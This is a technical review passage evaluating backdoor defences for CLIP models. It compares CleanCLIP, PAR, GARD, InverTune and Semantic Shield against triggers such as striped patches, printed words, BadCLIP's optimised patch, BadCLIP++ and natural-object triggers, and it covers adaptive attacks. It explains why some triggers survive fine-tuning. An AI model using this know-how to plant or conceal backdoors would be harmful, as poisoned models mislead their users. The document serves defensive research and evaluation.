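A second sweep varies the weight on CleanCLIP's separate image and caption losses, up to 1,000 times the default. Accuracy falls at the largest weights, while the ASR stays roughly constant. *Perturb and Recover* concludes that CleanCLIP removes this backdoor only by moving the model's parameters far from where they were, and that the extra losses contribute nothing. The sweep supports this conclusion for striped patches on one encoder. The conclusion doesn't extend to every trigger, since the original *CleanCLIP* (2023) found that training on the separate losses alone greatly lowered the ASR for the standard triggers. This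 also lowered accuracy, so the method keeps the ordinary contrastive loss as well.

PAR's own setting is the threshold $\tau$, which determines how far the encoders must move from their poisoned state. On a ViT-B/32 with the striped patch, raising it had these effects:

| Threshold $\tau$ | CA | COCO retrieval, top five | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 54.4 | 69.5 | 50.1 |
| 2.25 | 53.4 | 68.6 | 44.2 |
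| 2.3 | 52.3 | 65.0 | 40.6 |

CleanCLIP reached 54.7% accuracy on this model but left the ASR at 86.8%, so PAR has a large advantage at nearly equal accuracy. Pushing PAR further lowers the ASR by less than ten points, while losing another 2.1 points of ImageNet accuracy and 4.5 points of retrieval. *Perturb and Recover* reports that a higher threshold can remove the striped patch completely from a ResNet-50, but none of the values tested on the ViT came close.

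Wang and colleagues varied how much GARD's whole-image search may change each colour value. Against BadVision, a limit of 2/255 gave an accuracy of 61.77% and an ASR of 0.65%. The default of 8/255 gave 60.39% and 0.63%, so it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with no visible benefit against this attack. When they varied the size of the central patch, accuracy ranged from 60.07% to 61.27% with no trend. Differences of about a point in these tests may therefore be due more to variation between runs than to the setting.

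### Clean data as a further cost

Kong and colleagues observe that fine-tuning a whole suspect model often lowers clean accuracy, particularly when data are scarce. A repair may therefore preserve accuracy because the user supplied a lot of clean data.

Wang and colleagues tested how well the other repairs work on GARD's 20,000 ImageNet photos. In their main comparison, plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR had 500,000 CC3M pairs, and InverTune had 50,000 ImageNet photos. The attack success rates on a ViT-B/32 were:

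| Repair | BadNets, usual data | BadNets, GARD's data | BadCLIP, usual data | BadCLIP, GARD's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.09 | 99.73 | 89.61 | 99.91 |
| CleanCLIP | 31.46 | 99.79 | 77.48 | 99.92 |
| PAR | 41.16 | 97.95 | 19.59 | 99.86 |
| InverTune | 6.10 | 7.91 | 4.70 | 4.19 |
| GARD | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With the smaller set of clean images, the three methods that don't search for a weakness provide almost no protection against either patch, while InverTune's results hardly change. For a user with few clean images, the choice of method matters far more than a few points of accuracy.

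The test changes the captions as well as the amount of data, and it may also shorten training. Ten passes over 500,000 pairs in batches of 64 make about 78,000 updates to the model, while ten passes over 20,000 make about 3,100. If Wang and colleagues kept the number of passes the same, they ran the three methods with a twenty-fifth of the usual data and updates. PAR depends on changing the model a lot, so a short run should hurt it most. CleanCLIP alters the words of each caption, and new captions such as "a photo of a mushroom" have few words to alter.

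Wang and colleagues report only attack success rate for this comparison, not accuracy. The accuracy figures would show how much of GARD's lead on ImageNet comes from its training data. If CleanCLIP also scored around 60% after training on ImageNet photos, most of that lead would disappear.

GARD has its own need for data. With smaller balanced subsets of ImageNet, it gave these results:

| Clean photos | BadCLIP CA | BadCLIP ASR | BadVision CA | BadVision ASR |
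|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57.09 | 14.62 | 59.81 | 87.59 |
| 5,000 | 58.59 | 3.75 | 59.28 | 61.10 |
| 10,000 | 58.13 | 2.10 | 59.68 | 15.91 |
| 20,000 | 61.01 | 0.82 | 60.39 | 0.63 |

With one photo per class, GARD still blocks most BadCLIP attacks, but accuracy drops by 3.5 points instead of staying the same. Scarce data worsens both robustness and accuracy, which a trade-off curve drawn at one data size can't show. The number of updates probably fell with the number of photos here too, to about 160 for the smallest set. Running 200 passes over 1,000 photos would show whether GARD needs more varied photos or just more training.

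*Perturb and Recover* also reports that PAR does worse with less clean data. On a ResNet-50 with the striped patch, cutting the clean set from 250,000 pairs to 50,000 lowered clean accuracy from 53.0% to 48.4% and raised the attack success rate from 42.4% to 76.8%.

### The model that needs repair

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on how the model was backdoored. Wang and colleagues start from OpenAI's trained CLIP and add the backdoor by brief fine-tuning, as does *Perturb and Recover*. The original *CleanCLIP* tests used models backdoored during pre-training, which is closer to the threat from poisoned web data. Those models were only about 19% accurate on ImageNet, far less accurate than OpenAI's.

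*Perturb and Recover* trained one CLIP model from scratch on a million image-text pairs, some of them poisoned, and then repaired it with PAR. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 91.3% to 0.0%, while clean accuracy rose from 5.9% to 6.1%. The result shows that PAR can remove a backdoor planted during pre-training, but it is a poor test of whether PAR reduces clean accuracy, because the model had so little to lose.

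Stronger models seem to lose more accuracy. On a ViT-L/14 with larger input images, PAR lowered the ASR of a striped patch from 100% to zero, but accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.8%. *Perturb and Recover* calls this loss marginal, apparently by comparison with CleanCLIP's accuracy of 68.7%. A loss of 7.7 points is large for someone who chose the bigger model for its accuracy, but CleanCLIP is no real alternative here because it left the ASR at 84.5%.

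Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, trained models with different objectives on poisoned sets of 3 million and 6 million image-text pairs, then applied CleanCLIP. When the pre-training objective was stronger, CleanCLIP failed to remove the backdoor even after extensive tuning of its settings. A defender therefore can't assume that giving up an acceptable amount of accuracy will always protect the model. The result also complicates the use of CleanCLIP as a baseline, because how well a new method compares with it can depend on how the model under test was trained.

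### What the accuracy tests leave out

ImageNet has one label per photo, usually for a large object in the middle. COCO and Flickr30k captions mention the main subjects and rarely small details such as text. None of these tests was designed to measure how well a model recognises small details, which is the ability a defence against small patches is most likely to damage.

Ishmam and Thomas report only retrieval results on COCO and Flickr30k for Semantic Shield. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes tests on small objects, text in images, or data sets other than the two used for training. Since Semantic Shield appears to be the only published attention regulariser for these models, nobody seems to have measured the loss of clean accuracy that one would most expect from this approach.

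Like a backdoor trigger, a printed word is a small, high-contrast pattern that can change CLIP's answer. *Dyslexify*, which makes CLIP harder to fool with misleading words, barely lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos. It could lower accuracy much more on tasks that require reading text, such as searching scanned documents or shop signs, and ImageNet accuracy wouldn't measure that loss.

Researchers could test the effect on small objects with the existing COCO dataset, which outlines each labelled object. They could group objects by size, counting those that cover less than 1% of the image as small, and measure the model's accuracy on each group before and after the defence. If accuracy fell only for small objects, the defence would be discarding detail. An equal fall across sizes would point to general damage from fine-tuning.

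### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

CleanCLIP is the baseline in most of these studies, but it isn't the same baseline in each. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), a later study of backdoor removal, uses a third set-up:

| Study | Clean pairs | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perturb and Recover* | 250,000 | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 256 | 5 | about 4,900 |
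| Wang and colleagues | 500,000 | $4.5\times10^{-6}$ | 64 | 10 | about 78,100 |
| *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* | 100,000 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 64 | 10 | about 15,600 |

A defence's settings can matter more than the choice of defence. On a ResNet-50 with the BadCLIP backdoor, CleanCLIP had an accuracy of 54.0% and an ASR of 89.6% with the settings that Liang and colleagues chose when they introduced the attack. *Perturb and Recover* tuned CleanCLIP's settings on a different trigger and obtained nearly the same accuracy, 53.8%, with a much lower ASR, 40.1%.

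A fair comparison would therefore give every method the same poisoned model, the same clean pairs and the same amount of computation, and each method's settings would be tuned with equal effort on a trigger that doesn't appear in the final test. *Perturb and Recover* makes its comparison fairer by choosing PAR's threshold so that clean accuracy roughly matches CleanCLIP's on one model, which leaves only robustness to compare. Doing this at several levels, for example at clean accuracy losses of one, three and five points, would show whether the methods rank the same at each level.

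The defended model should also be compared with two reference models. Its accuracy drop from the model before poisoning is the total loss, and its drop from a copy of the poisoned model after plain fine-tuning on the same data is the part caused by the defence. Accuracy should be measured on data that no method trained on, since a test set that resembles one method's training data favours that method. Each setting needs at least three runs, because many of the accuracy gaps between these defences are under one percentage point.

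An attention regulariser such as Semantic Shield acts during training, so the clean accuracy of a model trained with it should be compared with that of a model trained on the same poisoned pairs for the same number of updates without the penalty. Ishmam and Thomas make this comparison, but not on images where the important detail is small.

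## Whether the defences hold against triggers they were not designed for

An attack success rate (ASR) is measured for one trigger, but an attacker can choose another. If researchers develop a defence while testing it on a fixed patch of random noise, they will keep the design choices that work on random noise. A good score on that patch is therefore weak evidence that the defence would work against stripes or a printed word. Researchers can check this by trying triggers unlike the ones the designers had in mind, or by running an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and plans around it.

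### A patch that starts close to the target

Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP's patch to survive fine-tuning on clean data. According to *BadCLIP*, fine-tuning removes an ordinary backdoor because the clean pairs conflict with what the poisoned pairs taught and gradually overwrite it. BadCLIP reduces that conflict by using a patch that, even before any poisoning, moves an image's embedding towards those of the target's captions and photos. The model then needs only small changes to link the patch to the target, and small changes are also harder to detect in the weights.

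If triggered images have nearly the same vectors as real photos of the target, nothing in the clean data pushes them away from those vectors. For example, the model already matches a real photo of a banana with a caption about bananas, so training on that pair yields only a small gradient and barely changes the model. In practice, Sun and colleagues found that triggered images seem to match the target's text more closely than its photos.

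A patch optimised this way can also fool a model that has no backdoor. When *Beyond Native Success* swapped encoders, BadCLIP's trigger succeeded about 10% of the time even with two clean encoders. A repair that perfectly restored the original CLIP might therefore leave a similar attack success rate. GARD's 0.82% is well below that, so GARD probably makes the model resist disruptive patches in general, although the two tests used different models and patches.

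### Stripes, triangles and printed words

The triggers in *Perturb and Recover* are much simpler, and the attacker needs no access to the model to make them. The paper replaces the random noise in two standard attacks with coloured stripes, pale triangles or the word "Watermarked". These are the attack success rates after each defence, in percent, on a ResNet-50:

| Trigger | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
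|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 75.1 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Patch of stripes | 82.0 | 62.3 | 42.4 |
| Overlay of random noise | 1.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Overlay of stripes | 7.0 | 61.8 | 0.1 |
| Overlay of triangles | 37.1 | 48.7 | 10.3 |
| Overlay of text | 59.1 | 42.4 | 18.1 |

Changing the patch's pattern but not its size raises the attack success rate against CleanCLIP from 14.5% to 62.3%. *Perturb and Recover* suggests that CleanCLIP and RoCLIP handle random noise well because they train on strong distortions that include something similar, whereas stripes remain visible after those distortions.

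One experiment supports this explanation. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions trained the model to ignore stripes, which lowered the ASR of the striped overlay from 61.8% to 0.1%. But it lowered the ASR of the text overlay only from 42.4% to 34.6%.

The objection also partly applies to PAR. PAR alters its training images too, adding random noise to some and blanking out a small area in others, although *Perturb and Recover* presents it as free of any bias towards particular triggers. The blanked area covers 0.5% to 1% of the image, and a standard 16×16 patch covers 0.5%. The noise helps even against the striped overlay, which isn't a noise trigger. The ASR for that trigger after PAR was 18.7% with blanking alone, 0.2% with noise alone and 0.1% with both.

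However, the paper's settings for every method, including PAR, were chosen using the striped patch on a ResNet-50, so PAR's good results on the overlays don't come from tuning on them. Of the triggers in the table, PAR handles the striped patch worst.

The hardest trigger to remove also depends on the encoder. With a ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 15.2% for the striped overlay and 91.4% for the triangles, the reverse of their order on the ResNet-50. PAR lowered the triangles' ASR to 15.9% on ImageNet, but the repaired model still retrieved a target caption for 91.5% of triggered COCO images. Testing only classification would therefore have made the backdoor seem mostly gone.

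The choice of target label also affects how well a defence works. With the same striped patch on a ResNet-50, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 37.7% when the target was "refrigerator" and 72.9% when it was "strawberry". PAR left 34.4% and 28.8%, which is 3 points lower than CleanCLIP for "refrigerator" and 44 points lower for "strawberry". Much of the defence literature uses only "banana" as the target.

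### A search that assumes a patch

InverTune has to identify the attacker's target before it can repair the model. According to Wang and colleagues, it searches for the target with a local adversarial patch, so the search may not work on a backdoor whose trigger covers the whole image.

Wang and colleagues tested InverTune on a BadCLIP model with "banana" as the target, replacing the local trigger with a global one and changing nothing else. InverTune misidentified the target as "screen" because the model classified 72.95% of the patched images as screens. The repair lowered the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from 93.77% to 72.62%. When they gave InverTune the correct target, the ASR fell to 3.45%, with the same clean accuracy of 54.59%.

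That second run shows that the failure came from starting with the wrong target. Given the right one, the later steps can remove a global backdoor, even though InverTune's trigger reconstruction favours small masks. On BadVision, whose trigger is also global, InverTune identified "maraca" as the target instead of "mushroom" and left an ASR of 55.70%. The true target ranked seventh among the model's predictions for patched images. Wang and colleagues don't report a run with the right target for BadVision, so they show the cause directly only for the modified BadCLIP attack.

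InverTune does work against some global triggers. In the same paper's main comparison on a ViT-B/32, it lowered the ASR from 99.86% to 1.98% for Blended and from 99.55% to 9.91% for SIG. Both use simple overlays, whereas the two triggers it failed against were optimised against the model. A simple fix might be to run the target search twice, once with a patch and once over the whole image, since GARD's whole-image search ranked the target, "mushroom", first among 1,000 classes on the BadVision model. The defender would still need a rule for choosing between the two results.

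GARD runs both kinds of search and seems to cope with triggers somewhat outside their limits. SIG's wave has an amplitude of 60 colour levels, far above the 8 that GARD's whole-image search allows, yet GARD lowered SIG's ASR to 0.88%. But all three local triggers in the study were in the bottom right corner, and Wang and colleagues did not test GARD on striped patches or printed words, which proved hard for the other repairs.

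### Attacks designed against GARD

Wang and colleagues also tested GARD against an attacker who knows its losses, search procedures and settings. They tried two strategies. In the first, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short repair while planting the backdoor and favours a backdoor that survives it. In the second, the attacker tries to leave GARD's searches little to find. The results on a ViT-B/32 were:

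| Attack | ASR before repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, ordinary | 99.94 | 0.82 |
| BadCLIP, simulated repair | 99.58 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP, evading the searches | 97.01 | 0.09 |
| BadVision, ordinary | 99.56 | 0.63 |
| BadVision, simulated repair | 99.84 | 0.76 |
| BadVision, evading the searches | 99.77 | 0.06 |

GARD kept the ASR below 1% in all four adaptive settings. But in three of them, the adaptive attack did worse against GARD than the ordinary one. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well. These results suggest the adaptation didn't work, so they are weaker evidence for GARD than the failure of a strong attack would be.

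The design of the attacks may partly explain this result. The attacker simulates a repair with two updates, while the real repair makes about 3,100. The attacker also only approximates how the repair changes the model. The second strategy minimises the same losses that GARD minimises to repair a model, so the attack may already have done part of the repair. The attacked models were also two to four points more accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones, which suggests that their training differed in other ways.

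GARD's designers built these attacks. That is normal for a first paper and better than no adaptive test, but the designers had no incentive to spend months improving an attack on their own method. The adaptive attack on DetectViT has the same limitation.

In a narrower, adaptive test of PAR, *Perturb and Recover* repaired a model poisoned with the striped overlay, poisoned it again and repaired it a second time. The second repair could have returned the model to its first poisoned state, which is far enough from the second to satisfy PAR's loss. It didn't, and the ASR fell from 98.0% to 0.1%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 58.6% to 53.5% after the first repair and to 48.2% after the second. However, the attacker in this test doesn't change the trigger or the training to resist PAR.

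### BadCLIP++ and its nineteen defences

*BadCLIP++*, published by Liang, Jing and colleagues in February 2026, presents a successor to BadCLIP. The trigger is a small pattern like a QR code. The poisoned captions keep their original description of the photo and also mention the target, so methods that look for captions that don't fit their images have less of a mismatch to detect. According to the abstract, the attack success rate stays above 99.90% under nineteen defences.

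The paper's own tables don't support that claim. Eleven of the nineteen are detectors or filters, which the paper scores by how well they identify poisoned models or images, not by ASR. These are the results for the other eight, in percent, on a ResNet-50:

| Defence | ASR, BadCLIP | ASR, BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.50 | 99.99 |
| CleanCLIP | 89.60 | 99.98 |
| CleanerCLIP | 1.61 | 96.32 |
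| TSC (two-stage retraining) | 96.57 | 99.99 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 99.68 | 99.91 |
| UBT (unlearning suspicious pairs) | 0.02 | 98.67 |
| RoCLIP | 90.13 | 97.05 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Only four of the eight figures for BadCLIP++ are above 99.90%, and SafeCLIP stops the attack. *BadCLIP++* dismisses SafeCLIP because it leaves a clean accuracy of only 15.21%. Most of that loss comes from how the paper applied the method, since SafeCLIP's clean accuracy was only 20.94% in the same set-up without an attack.

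CleanerCLIP and UBT almost eliminate BadCLIP but fail against its successor. Success against BadCLIP therefore doesn't show that either method solves the problem of optimised patches.

At the paper's settings, a filter based on the DAO outlier score caught 68.38% of the poisoned images. That leaves about 474 of the 1,500 planted, more than the 300 that gave Carlini and Terzis's patch attack an even chance of success in a model trained from scratch.

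BDetCLIP, which compares an image with contrasting prompts, seems to separate triggered images from clean ones far better than the paper's text suggests. The paper describes all the detectors as close to random. It measures detection by the area under the precision-recall curve and treats a lower value as better. When 30% of the test images carry a trigger, random scores give about 30%, and the lowest possible value is about 17%, which occurs when every triggered image lies at the same end of the ranking. BDetCLIP's value for BadCLIP++ is 17.41%, which is close to the best possible by the paper's own convention.

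The attack's persistence also depends partly on who trains the model. The full attack adds two terms to the training loss, which only someone who controls training can do. CleanCLIP left the ASR at 99.98% with these terms and lowered it to 81.13% without them. The second figure, though still high, is the relevant one for an attacker who can only add poisoned pairs to a web data set.

*BadCLIP++* also offers a theoretical explanation of why clean fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor. Let $g_{\text{ft}}$ be the gradient of the loss on clean data and $g_{\text{bd}}$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the attack works. After one clean update with step size $\eta$, the backdoor loss changes by at most

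$$
\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} \le -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}}, g_{\text{ft}}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2
$$

where $\kappa$ limits how sharply the backdoor loss curves. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small enough step on clean data doesn't weaken the backdoor. The proof that they don't oppose each other requires the triggered images' average vector to lie very close to that of real target images, compared with the distance between target and non-target images. The model must also stay in a flat region around the poisoned solution. (The abstract calls the result a bound on the attack success rate, but the inequality bounds the loss.)

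These conditions are demanding. With $\theta$ as the angle between the gradients, the right-hand side is at most zero only if

$$
\eta \le \frac{2\cos\theta\,\lVert g_{\text{bd}}\rVert}{\kappa\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert}
$$

The theorem allows $\cos\theta$ to be zero, in which case no step is small enough. In the paper's measurements, the average cosine was 0.0349 and the maximum curvature was $1.6\times10^5$. If the two gradients are equally long, the limit is about $4.4\times10^{-7}$, a tenth of the $4.5\times10^{-6}$ learning rate in the paper's fine-tuning tests. The comparison is rough because the optimiser rescales each update. Still, the ASR of 99.99% after ten passes of fine-tuning is better evidence than the theorem that the backdoor persists.

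The theorem also doesn't cover repairs that deliberately move the model a long way, as PAR does. *BadCLIP++* doesn't test PAR, InverTune, GARD or Semantic Shield, and none of the nineteen defences it does test constrains or inspects attention. Its defence tests mainly use a ResNet-50, which has no image tokens for an attention regulariser to act on. The paper therefore provides no evidence about whether constraining attention would stop this attack.

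Semantic Shield may work less well when a poisoned image's caption still describes the photo correctly, because its weighting penalises mismatched captions and would reduce the weight of an accurate one less.

### Triggers that belong in the picture

All these triggers add something foreign to an image. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* instead uses an ordinary visual concept as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the image, and reports that such backdoors resist existing defences. The QR-like pattern of BadCLIP++ is also less foreign, since real QR codes appear on posters and packaging. In a physical test, BadCLIP++ succeeded 65.03% of the time, against 17.86% for BadNets and zero for the original BadCLIP.

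If the trigger were a real object in the photo, such as a red umbrella, CLIPGuard could remove it only by deleting that object. DetectViT looks for attention heads that converge on one small region, but heads in a clean model may also converge on a prominent umbrella. Semantic Shield would have to treat the umbrella as irrelevant, although "umbrella" is the kind of knowledge element it makes the model attend to. GARD uses the vector of each unaltered photo as its reference, and that vector would already be wrong for photos with an umbrella.

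Natural triggers also give the defender an advantage. Some clean training images will contain umbrellas with correct captions, whereas none will contain a planted patch. If one image in a hundred shows an umbrella, GARD's 20,000 photos include about 200 examples that contradict the backdoor. A common trigger would also cause visible errors in ordinary accuracy tests. An attacker would therefore prefer a rare concept, which appears in few clean images but is also harder to find in a photo when needed. Caption filters could also help, because a poisoned image's caption is still false when the trigger is an umbrella.

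### What an independent test would need

The evidence for Semantic Shield has the largest gap. Ishmam and Thomas report no adaptive test, and the only local trigger they test is a plain patch. Wang and colleagues designed adaptive attacks only against GARD, so their comparison tests CleanCLIP, PAR and InverTune only against standard attacks. CleanCLIP has at least been tested against BadCLIP, an attack designed to defeat fine-tuning.

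In an independent test, a team with no stake in the defence would choose the triggers, and the defence's designers would fix the code and every setting before learning what they were. The triggers would include noise, stripes, text, an optimised patch, a whole-image pattern and a natural object, with several targets and random positions. The team would also measure each trigger's attack success rate (ASR) on a model without a backdoor, which is the rate a perfect repair would leave.

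To test adaptive attacks, the team would need the defence's code and about as much computing time as its designers used. It should report attacks at several strengths, because an attacker may accept a lower success rate to avoid detection. If an adaptive attack does worse than the ordinary one, the team should treat it as unfinished.

Testing Semantic Shield would require training a vision transformer on poisoned data, with the attention loss alone in some runs and the full method in others. The triggers should include an object that a knowledge element could name, and some of the poisoned captions should be partly true.

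Even if a defence stopped all of 20 triggers drawn at random from a large family, up to about 14% of that family could still defeat it (at the 95% confidence level), and an attacker who knows the defence would look for those triggers.
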